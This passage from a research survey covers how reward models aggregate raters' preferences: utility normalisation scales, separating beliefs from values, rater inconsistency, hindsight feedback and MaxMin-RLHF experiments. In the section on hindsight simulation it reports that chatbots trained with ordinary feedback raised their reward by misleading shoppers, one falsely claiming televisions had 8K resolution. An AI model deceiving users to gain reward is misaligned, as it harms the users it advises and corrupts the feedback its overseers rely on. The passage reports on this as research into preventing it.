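Peitler and Schlag use Pearce's example of five kindergarten children to show why preferences about unavailable options can matter. Under option $x$, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option $y$, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer $x$. If only the available options count, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so $x$ wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes, for each of the four, an unavailable option in which that child dies and the others get 1,001 toys, then one toy becomes a negligible part of each of those four children's ranges, and $y$ wins by almost 5 to 4.

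The opposite concern is that feasibility itself can matter. In Sen's example, a polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and the setting for public policy, where officials often make a series of yes-or-no decisions that should be consistent.

They apply the setting version to a firm that can charge students \$20 and adults \$35, or everyone \$30. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The single price reduces the students' surplus from \$10,000 to \$2,500 and raises the adults' from \$61,250 to \$80,000, so it gives the larger total in dollars. The 0–1 scale has natural limits here, since the firm will not sell below cost and nobody has to buy. On that scale, students fall from 0.25 to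 about 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33, so separate prices give the larger total if there are equal numbers of students and adults.

A reward model's training data resemble a long series of yes-or-no decisions, which favours the setting version. When the menu has only two responses, the menu version is a majority vote, because every rater who isn't indifferent gives one response 1 and the other 0. Scoring this way would discard the strength of preference that the 0–1 scale was supposed to preserve.

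The developer must also decide whether each rater's 0–1 scale covers one prompt or many. Suppose A cares ten times as much about one prompt as about another, B has the opposite priorities, and they disagree about both. If each prompt has its own scale, both disputes are ties and are settled by coin tosses. If one scale covers both prompts, each rater wins the dispute they care more about. Counting that dispute as 1 point and the other as 0.1, each rater gets 1 point instead of an expected 0.55, so both prefer the common scale. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, discusses the same choice between normalising within one decision and over all possible decisions. For reward models, the common scale requires information that ordinary labels barely contain, because raters compare responses to the same prompt and never say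 which prompt matters more to them.

### Scales that count every option

The 0–1 scale depends only on a rater's best and worst options. Sprumont describes two colleagues who regularly have lunch together. If there are two restaurants and they disagree about which is better, going to each half the time seems fair. Now suppose there are ten restaurants. The first colleague likes nine of them equally and dislikes the tenth, while the second likes only the tenth. Sprumont asks whether going to the tenth half the time is still fair. Someone who thinks the number of restaurants matters will find the 0–1 scale too insensitive, because adding duplicate options doesn't change it.

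Other scales take into account the options between a person's best and worst. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that giving everyone's utilities the same variance is the most plausible way to give people an equal say. For example, with two raters and ten outcomes, one rater might give five outcomes 1 and five outcomes 0, while the other gives one outcome 1, one outcome 0 and the rest 0.5. On the 0–1 scale, the first rater has strong views on most choices and usually decides them. Equalising the variance multiplies the second rater's weight by about 2.2 relative to the first's.

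Stuart Armstrong long favoured a scale on which each person's best option is worth 1 and the average option 0. One point on this scale is what a person would gain by choosing the option themselves instead of having it picked at random. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he lists the scale's faults, including that the average changes if someone adds an exact copy of an existing option. In the lunch example with ten restaurants, the first colleague's average is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The scale stretches the first colleague's remaining 0.1 and the second's remaining 0.9 to one point each, which gives the first colleague nine times the second's weight.

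The next table compares the three scales in the back-pain example. Each number is A's weight relative to B's, measured against the original 0–1 utilities. H beats G when this number is above 0.75. Every outcome on the list counts equally, and B gives the hospital stay 0.5. In the last row, the developer lists four kinds of clinician separately, although neither rater cares which one the user sees.

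| List of outcomes | 0–1 | Equal variance | Best and average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1.00 (H) | 0.91 (H) | 1.29 (H) |
| With a long hospital stay | 0.50 (G) | 0.44 (G) | 0.64 (G) |
| With four kinds of clinician | 1.00 (H) | 0.73 (G) | 0.37 (G) |

The 0–1 scale is the only one of the three that is unaffected by the harmless subdivision. The other two have the advantage that a developer can count unlikely outcomes less. If the hospital stay makes up 1% of the list instead of 20%, equal variance gives A a weight of 0.84, and H stays ahead. On the 0–1 scale, any outcome on the list has its full effect, however improbable.

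To deal with copied options, Armstrong replaces the average option with a random dictator, which picks a randomly chosen person's favourite, as a fully proportional chatbot would. Copies and options that nobody wants then have no effect. But this remedy favours majorities twice. If nine of ten raters want one response and the tenth wants another, a random dictator already gives the nine most of what they want, and the scale then stretches the small gain still available to them. Each of the nine gets nine times the tenth rater's weight, so together they outweigh that rater by 81 to 1. Armstrong acknowledges this double counting but has no fix that satisfies him.

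### Texts have no agreed best or worst

All these scales require a list of options, but a chatbot could produce an astronomical number of texts, and no rater will ever see the best and worst of them. A reward model can score those texts, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper or lower limit, and a model's scores are least reliable for text unlike its training data.

A developer can instead use the highest and lowest scores in a sample of responses, but these depend on the sample size. Suppose two raters' scores have the same standard deviation, but the first rater's follow a normal distribution and the second's follow a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values. In samples of ten responses, their ranges average 3.1 and 3.2 standard deviations. In samples of 1,000, they average 6.5 and 9.6. Drawing more responses would cut the second rater's relative weight by about a third,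 even though neither rater's preferences changed. Scaling scores to equal variance avoids this problem.

Another option is to choose two anchors in advance. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the 0–1 scale as giving 1 to a "good" option and 0 to a "bad" one, which are usually, but not necessarily, the best and the worst. For medical prompts, a developer could use full recovery and permanent disability. Adding new outcomes would then not change the scale, and any that fell outside the anchors would score above 1 or below 0. The developer would have to defend treating the distance between the anchors as equal for everyone, which is an ethical assumption.

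Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a single anchor. They combine separate reward models for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness by comparing each response with a reference response and adding up

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Each term is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats the reference on property $i$. If judgments of the properties are independent given the prompt and the response, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats the reference on all of them. Raising the reward adds almost nothing to a term when the response is already far above the reference, but when it is far below, each point of reward lost lowers the term by about one point.

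In one example, a response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same total, but the transformed score favours the first response, which has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, compared with 45% for the second. Training on transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than training on raw rewards did.

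Wang and colleagues do not apply their formula to raters in place of properties. For single responses, doing so would amount to multiplying the raters' chances of preferring the response to the reference, much like the product rule described earlier. Bradley–Terry rewards suffice for this formula because subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary zero point. But the choice of reference then matters as much as the list of outcomes does for the 0–1 scale. Suppose one response scores 4 points above the reference for A and level with it for B, while another scores 1.5 points above it for both. The balanced response wins, with a log product of −0.40 against −0.71. If the developer instead picks a reference that both raters score 4 points higher than the first one, the lopsided response wins, with −4.71 against −5.16. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the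 reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses.

### How ordinary training weights strong preferences

Standard reward models don't normalise utilities, but they still weight raters unequally. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) explain how in *The Sign Estimator*. Like Gölz and colleagues, they assume that all raters are equally prone to labelling errors, which puts the raters' utilities on a common scale, measured in Bradley–Terry points. They then examine whether training recovers the raters' average utility on that scale.

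A 0–1 scale often does not make different people's utilities comparable, because a rater can't choose a response more than 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a new response to the current one by 1 point, and 30% prefer the current one by 10 points. The new response lowers average utility by 2.3 points. But the majority chooses it in 73% of their labels, so it wins 51% of all labels and the reward model scores it higher. If the minority's loss were 1,000 points instead of 10, the labels would look the same.

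For a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features, Aouad and colleagues derive the exact weighting when the differences in features, $X$, between the two responses follow a normal distribution. Rater $i$ has a list $\theta_i$ of how much each feature matters, and the fitted reward points in the direction

$$\hat\theta\;\propto\;\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i,\qquad w_i=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(\theta_i\cdot X)\big].$$

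The quantity $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the variance of a single label. It is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to pick either of two responses and about 0.01 for one who picks the same response 99% of the time, so raters whose choices are more predictable get less weight. Strong preferences still count for more than weak ones, but their influence levels off at the equivalent of one full vote, because $w_i$ falls in inverse proportion to the size of $\theta_i$ and the product of the two approaches a fixed size. This contradicts Aouad and colleagues' statement that the influence of raters with extremely strong preferences disappears in the limit.

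Their alternative, the sign estimator, changes the loss function so that the reward model only has to put the more popular response of each pair first, rather than match the percentage of raters who choose each response. This recovers the ranking by average utility if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every rater who likes a response more than average there is another who likes it less by the same amount. That assumption excludes cases like the 70–30 example, where a small group has a great deal at stake. There the sign estimator makes the same mistake as ordinary training, because 51% of the labels favour the new response.

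Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated raters, or "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. They had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from a public data set on helpfulness. They then estimated each twin's utilities from these probabilities and treated the average as correct. With 200,000 training labels, ordinary training pointed 63° away from the correct direction and the sign estimator 41°. The share of pairs ranked wrongly fell from about 13% to under 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that uses raters' identities to sort them into groups. The simulation didn't impose symmetry, so the sign estimator tolerates some departure from it. But the twins' probabilities differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, and real people may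 vary more than a language model's simulations of them.

The average in this experiment uses the size of labelling errors as its common unit, whereas the relative utilitarian sum uses the length of each rater's range. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* defends a similar unit, the smallest difference a person can notice, which Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881. It describes the result as "one person one vote" adjusted for people's needs, because someone who is sensitive to finer differences gets more weight. One advantage of such a unit is that it doesn't change when a hospital stay is added to the list. With labels, though, it doesn't separate how carefully a rater labels from how strong their preferences are, so a tired rater who clicks at random half the time looks the same as one with weak preferences.

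### Exaggeration

A 0–1 scale prevents the simplest kind of exaggeration, since a rater who multiplies every utility by ten ends up with the same scores. Raters can still gain by misreporting where options fall within the scale. In the original example, F wins the equal-weight sum although A would rather have H. If A reports 0.7 for F instead of 0.9, F's total drops to 1.6 and H wins. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalisation that respects the Pareto principle is immune to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

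The list of outcomes gives raters more ways to gain by lying, and the best lie depends on the rule. Under the sum, A loses half of A's weight by admitting how much worse a hospital stay would be, and can get it back by claiming that the stay is no worse than a clinic visit. Raters therefore gain by hiding strong feelings about things that won't happen. Under maximin, they gain by inventing a wonderful outcome. If B claims that some unavailable treatment is twice as far above *a* as *b* is, B's scores fall by half, to 0.45 for F, 0.4 for G and 0.325 for H. A gives all three at least 0.8, so B alone now decides their ranking. A can respond by inventing an even better outcome, and the rule doesn't limit how far the two can go.

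Pairwise labels leave less room for exaggeration, but they don't eliminate it. If a utility difference of 0.2 leads an honest rater to mark H as better than G 73% of the time, a rater with the same utilities can more than double their effect on the margin between the two by always marking H as better.

Honest raters can distort a scale as well. On a seven-point scale, one person may use every number and another only 3 to 5. If the second person feels just as strongly as the first, stretching both sets of ratings to the full 0–1 range corrects for a difference in habits, but it exaggerates the second person's preferences if they are milder. The ratings alone do not show which is true.

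## Can beliefs and values be recovered from raters' answers?

Relative utilitarianism with fixed weights, relative maximin and the rules between them need only each rater's expected utility for each response, on a 0–1 scale. This single number combines the rater's beliefs and values. A developer who averages beliefs, weights raters by accuracy or discounts spurious unanimity needs the beliefs and values separately. Ordinary labels don't provide the expected utilities, or the beliefs and values behind them.

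### From a full ranking to a few labels

Savage's theorem separates a person's beliefs from their values by using their whole ranking of acts. Choices between bets reveal the beliefs. Suppose rater B is offered two bets that both lead to a clinic visit (*b*), B's favorite outcome, if they win, and leave the user to manage alone (*a*), B's least favorite, if they lose. The first wins if the user gives up on the home routine, and the second wins if a roulette ball lands in a marked 90% of the slots. B is indifferent between them, so B's probability that the user gives up is 0.9. The axioms ensure that bets with other prizes would give the same probability. Bets with known odds then measure B's utilities.

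This method requires a ranking of every act, meaning every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that no chatbot could bring about. With four outcomes and two states there are 16 acts, and responses F, G and H cover only three of them. Savage also assumes infinitely many states, so that he can compare any event with ever finer ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially the same result in 2018 with only two constant acts, but this still requires far more information than a handful of labels provides.

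Raters A and B both value F at 0.9 and G at 0.8, so they label that pair alike despite their opposite beliefs and values. Their labels on H differ, but adding H doesn't solve the problem, because Rater C in the next table shares A's belief and disagrees with B about *a* and *b*, yet gives all three responses the same expected utilities as B.

| | Probability of "they follow" | *a*: alone | *b*: clinician | *c*: nurse call | *d*: pharmacist | F | G | H |
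|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Rater C | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

No number of labels on F, G and H can distinguish B from C, but a single question about outcomes can, such as whether it is better for the user to manage alone or to see a clinician.

Labels on other responses give only a little information about beliefs. A prefers the pharmacist to the nurse by 0.2 when everyone gets the service, and by 0.02 when it is only a fallback for users who give up on the routine. The ratio, 0.1, is A's probability that a user gives up. For B the differences are 0.15 and 0.135, so B's probability is 0.9. A developer who saw only the direction of each preference would learn nothing about these probabilities, because each rater prefers the same service in both cases. The developer could estimate the sizes of the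 preferences from error rates if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta=5$, as in the earlier example. But estimating the probability to within ten percentage points (one standard error) would take about 400 independent labels from A on each pair, and about 1,500 from B.

### When some states matter more than others

Even a complete ranking reveals beliefs only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives a short proof. Take any other belief $q$ that assigns every state a positive probability. Then

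$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right].$$

The term in brackets is a utility that varies with the state. Both sides of the equation give every act the same value, so we cannot tell from the rater's choices between acts whether they believe $p$ or $q$. Savage's axioms hold in either case.

Baccelli points out that we could even attribute the same belief to everyone. The apparent factual dispute between A and B would then be a dispute about which users matter more, as in the earlier case where B cares more about frail users. Values are easier to recover because, within each state, all these interpretations give the same ranking of outcomes and of the differences between outcomes. The exception is a state that never affects the rater's choices, because the rater either thinks it is impossible or doesn't care what happens in it.

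This ambiguity does not affect rules that use only 0–1 expected utilities, because both sides of the equation are equal. But it does affect rules that average forecasts or reward accurate ones, because they treat $p$ as a statement of fact.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She loves him and would enjoy money more if he recovered. Suppose a dollar would then be worth twice as much to her, and she is indifferent between winning \$100 if he recovers and winning \$100 if he doesn't. Someone who ignored her feelings would infer that she puts his chances of recovery at 50%, but she actually puts them at one in three. Savage knew of the difficulty and wrote to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

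Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Tsakas reviews several attempts. Some ask people to make hypothetical choices, for instance under stated probabilities. Others use situations in which people can influence the state themselves. Still others use many repeated choices after independent signals, which are unavailable for a one-off event.

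Tsakas's own method adds a second event, a *proxy*, that the person doesn't care about once the state is known. In the example, the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows the result, she doesn't care whether he took the drug or a placebo. Her bets on whether he took the drug can therefore reveal her beliefs about it.

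A developer could use the same idea by sending a reminder to a random half of the users who get the home routine. Let $x$ be a rater's probability that a user who followed the routine got the reminder, and $y$ the same probability for a user who gave up. Because half of all users got it, the rater's overall probability $m$ that a user follows must satisfy

$$m\,x+(1-m)\,y=\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{\tfrac12-y}{x-y}.$$

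If $x$ is 0.6 and $y$ is 0.3, $m$ is about 67%. Bayes' rule then gives 80% for users with a reminder and 53% for those without. The method fails if the rater thinks the reminder has no effect, because $x$ and $y$ are then equal. It is unreliable if the rater expects only a small effect. For example, with $x$ at 0.51, changing $y$ from 0.48 to 0.49 moves $m$ from 67% to 50%.

### Raters' beliefs about the AI itself

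A rater may also have beliefs about how competent the AI will be after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so the right label depends on how well the car will drive after training.

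Their model assumes that raters judge each action by its *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the average action of the AI they imagine, if that AI takes over afterwards. The chance that a rater prefers one stretch of behaviour, $\tau_1$, to another, $\tau_2$, is

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{\tau_1}\gamma^tA^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\tau_2}\gamma^tA^{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

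Here $s_t$ is the AI's situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, $\gamma$ discounts later steps and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the rater labels. An earlier model has the same form but assumes that raters imagine a perfect AI.

Dandekar and colleagues then bound the damage from a mistaken belief. Let $J^*$ be the expected return of the best policy that any labelling of the available pairs could produce. If a rater's estimate of one action's value is off by $\delta$, the trained policy's return $J$ satisfies

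$$J\;\ge\;J^*-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.5 causes a loss of at most 5. If there are several errors, $\delta$ is the largest of them. The theorem assumes that raters compare single steps and make no labelling mistakes, and that training stores a separate choice for every situation and matches every label. A neural network doesn't meet these assumptions, because a label about one situation can change its behaviour in others.

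The bound also requires $\delta$ to measure the distance from an accurate belief. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal more loosely, to include any belief that leads to the best labels, and the bound can then fail. Suppose a risky move leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, a safe move is worth 0, and the trained AI would always lose after the risky move. A rater who puts the chance of losing at 51% correctly chooses the safe move, and one who puts it at 49% chooses the risky one. Their estimates of the risky move's value differ by only 0.04. That gap could be even smaller, but the risky move would still be worth 1 less than the safe one.

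In a simulation, an AI crossed a small grid with cliffs and made random moves at a fixed rate, while simulated raters assumed a rate that could be wrong. When half of the AI's moves were random, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed perfect control. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates, but at 10%, raters who wrongly assumed perfect control did better (3.11 against 1.47).

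Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about an AI affect real people's labels. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one clip showed a faster manoeuvre and the other a more cautious one. After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group.

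The crash video lowered people's opinion of the car, judging by GPT-4's ratings of their written comments on the skills the car still needed. It also made them favour cautious driving more than people who watched the safe video did ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

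The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The videos may have affected confidence as well as preferences, so this filter could have contributed to the difference. Seeing a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Still, random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups started with different values, and their labels differed after a single video. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative samples of the current AI's behaviour during labelling. They warn that a developer who hid the AI's failures would be manipulating the labels.

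### Raters who contradict themselves

All these methods assume that raters have stable beliefs and values. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) checks this in two data sets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. In the other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues first compared each person's ratings of very similar items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The PluriHarms figure includes prompts that differ in meaning and may deserve different ratings. When the prompts differed only in wording, 17% of rating pairs were more than 30 points apart.

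Even these gaps don't prove that a rater's values are unstable. One PluriHarms rater scored a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The rater may have pictured a saboteur in the first case and an engineer in the second, and so expected different consequences.

Their second measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across same-sized random groups of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the ratings. The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

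Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from simulated panels of five raters and appears to add two results together. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11, for a total of 28. Removing the inconsistent half alone would therefore flip the label for about 11% of prompts. It would also raise the average rating by about 6.6 points, not 13.2, which is the gap between the two halves.

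The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency in this data set, because Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from mild to severe. A careful rater who separated mild from severe prompts in every theme could have a ratio near 1, the same as one who answered at random. Filtering by this ratio would remove many of the more permissive raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

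Background information about raters doesn't separate beliefs from values either. Li and colleagues measured each person's demographics, values, moral attitudes and empathy, but not what they expected to happen after a prompt. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between them, while features of the prompts explained 27%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings. That experience could have changed their expectations, their values or both.

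### Questions that separate forecasts from values

The simplest way to learn a rater's forecast is to ask for it: "Of 100 people who get this routine, how many will keep it up for five days?" If the developer can later check the result, it can pay raters for accuracy. Under one standard formula, a rater earns \$1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the user followed the routine and 0 if not. B, who believes the probability is 0.1, expects to earn 91 cents by reporting 0.1 and 75 cents by reporting 0.5. Unlike the wife in Tsakas's example, most raters have no personal stake in a stranger's back pain, so money should be worth the same to them whatever the result.

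A developer can learn raters' values without relying on their forecasts by asking them to compare stated outcomes, as in the question that separated B from C. This works if the developer describes the outcomes in enough detail that raters don't add their own forecasts.

Comparisons within a state can show that values depend on the state. A developer might ask which service is better for a user who has given up on the routine, and then which is better for one who has followed it. If the answers differ, the utility of an outcome depends on the state. If they agree, one state may still matter nine times as much as the other, because that would not change which service ranks higher in either state.

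The developer can address this by telling B that exactly half of users follow the routine, then asking whether F or G is better. If B's 0.1 was a forecast, F is now worth only 0.5, and B switches to G. If B already believed "half" but cared more about frail users who give up, F is still worth 0.9, and B keeps choosing it. The same question would expose the spurious unanimity between A and B in the original example, since both would switch to G.

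To place a nurse call on a rater's 0–1 scale, the developer can offer the rater gambles between their own best and worst outcomes until one seems exactly as good as the call. The call's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Using the home routine in place of the nurse call gives the expected utility of F, which already includes the rater's forecast. People may find such questions hard, and their answers may conflict with their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes choose one option but give a higher number to the one they rejected.

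Developers can also ask raters for their reasons. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt and to explain every decision briefly. Three people judged each of 107 prompts. One response to a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work was accepted because it balanced moral principle with career obligations and offered realistic options. That reason mixes a value with a forecast of what would work, and the study did not code the two separately. Some disagreements were about neither values nor forecasts. For example, a question about Malaysia's independence could be read as referring to Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963.

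For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of participants, which Chua and colleagues take as evidence that choosing a single winner discards valid answers. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have produced two or more such responses for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure therefore mainly shows that participants were easy to satisfy. Their written reasons are better evidence that the rejected alternatives had merit.

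### Feedback after the consequences

A developer can also reduce the need for forecasts by showing raters what happens before asking for their judgment. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight simulation in *RLHS*. In ordinary RLHF, raters' judgments depend on what they expect to happen, so a chatbot can raise its reward by making them too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, a separate model simulates what the user does with the answer and what follows, and the rater gives feedback after seeing the result. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the rater about what will happen, provided its answers can't influence how the simulator represents the world.

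Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise shoppers who can't see all the products' features. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, served as both the simulator and the rater during training. During ordinary training, satisfaction rose while shoppers' actual results got worse. In one example, a chatbot with ordinary training falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

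They then recruited 200 people, half of whom used each chatbot. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale, first after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price.

| Measure | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
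|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular until people learned what they had bought. The researchers gave participants their requirements, so the study isolates mistaken beliefs and doesn't test disagreement about values. Its outcomes were also simple and quick to reveal, unlike the effects of most medical advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

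With raters like A and B, hindsight would replace two conflicting forecasts with the simulator's single one. They would still disagree about whether managing alone or seeing a clinician is better. The method therefore combines beliefs and values separately, and the raters do not influence the forecast.

The form of the feedback then matters. Suppose 30% of simulated users follow the routine, so that both raters would prefer G on average, as in the earlier 30% example. But if the raters compare one simulated result of F with G at a time, A prefers F in the 30% of cases where the user copes alone, and B prefers F in the 70% where the user ends up at a clinic. With equal numbers of comparisons from each rater, F wins half and ties with G, although both raters would be better off with G. Averaging 0–1 scores over many simulated results would avoid this mistake.

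### How many questions each rule needs

The next table gives a rough estimate, which does not come from any study, for the three responses and four outcomes in the back-pain example. Finding a rater's best and worst outcomes takes up to four comparisons. Four yes-or-no questions about gambles then place the utility of each remaining outcome within about 0.03, since each answer halves the range of possible values.

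| Rule | What the rater answers | Questions per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Every pair of responses | 3 |
| Relative utilitarianism, relative maximin | Best and worst outcomes, gambles on three responses | 16 |
| Sum with belief-dependent or accuracy-based weights | The same, plus one forecast | 17 |
| Separate forecasts and values | Best and worst outcomes, gambles on the two others, one forecast | 13 |

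Checking that a forecast really is a forecast, by asking a question with a stated probability, would add one question to each of the last two rows. With ten responses that lead to the same four outcomes, votes on every pair would take 45 questions and relative utilitarianism would take 44. Asking for forecasts and values separately would take about 22, because raters value each outcome only once and then make one forecast per response. If follow-up data supplied the forecasts, 12 questions would be enough.

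These estimates assume that raters never make mistakes. Even if they don't, errors of 0.03 could reverse the order of G and H, whose sums differ by only 0.05, and settling the order would take a fifth gamble for each utility. Random errors also tend to lower the minimum across many raters, which is a particular problem for maximin. To measure how consistent each rater is, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person over a whole project. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add \$250 to a \$5,000 labelling budget.

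## What training experiments show about averaging and maximin

Several research teams have trained language models to serve the worst-off group of raters, mostly using simulated raters. None of the studies below rescaled each rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1. These experiments test maximin more as a training method than as a principle of fairness.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced the method that much of the later work builds on or uses for comparison. First, it sorts raters into a chosen number of groups and learns a reward model for each:

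1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the model that makes that rater's labels most probable.
3. Refit each model to the labels of its assigned raters, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.

The algorithm then trains the language model in small steps. At each step, it calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and trains on the rewards of the group with the lowest average. It therefore applies maximin to the whole policy, not to each response.

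In a small test with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on one pooled reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test trained Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. It had three pairs of groups with opposed preferences, with 40 raters in each group. After four rounds, the sorting procedure had put every rater in the right group. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. The table gives the trained models' win rates by the first and second group's standards. The last column shows the results when the first group had ten times as many raters as the second.

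| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert answers | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The last column shows that pooling can serve a small group badly. In the first pair, the pooled reward model predicted only 42% of the smaller group's labels correctly, which is worse than random guessing. But MaxMin-RLHF apparently trained on equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, MaxMin-RLHF raised the lower of the two win rates by 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points, and with only 50 prompts, chance could explain differences of that size.

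The comparison also changes two things at once, because MaxMin-RLHF both learns separate reward models and combines them by taking the minimum. Training on the average of the same two reward models would show how much the minimum adds, but the results don't include that test.

An example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows why it matters both to train separate reward models and to choose the right rule for combining them. Half of the raters give three responses utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half give them 0, ½ and 1. Pooling the labels produces a tie on every pair, so a single reward model can't identify the second response as a compromise. With a separate reward model for each group, the developer can see that this response gives everyone ½. Maximizing either the minimum or the product of the utilities then selects it, but maximizing the sum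 still leaves a three-way tie. Zhong and colleagues also prove limits on how much a policy trained on finite data can lose under the sum, the product or the minimum. They assume that the developer knows which group gave each label and that raters answer honestly.

### When the worst-served group is small

A separate reward model for a small group has few labels to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the raters fell. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once its share reached about 20%.

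An alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of features from everyone's labels and then how much each group cares about each feature. If both groups want correct answers, for example, the majority's labels help the model recognise correct answers for the minority too.

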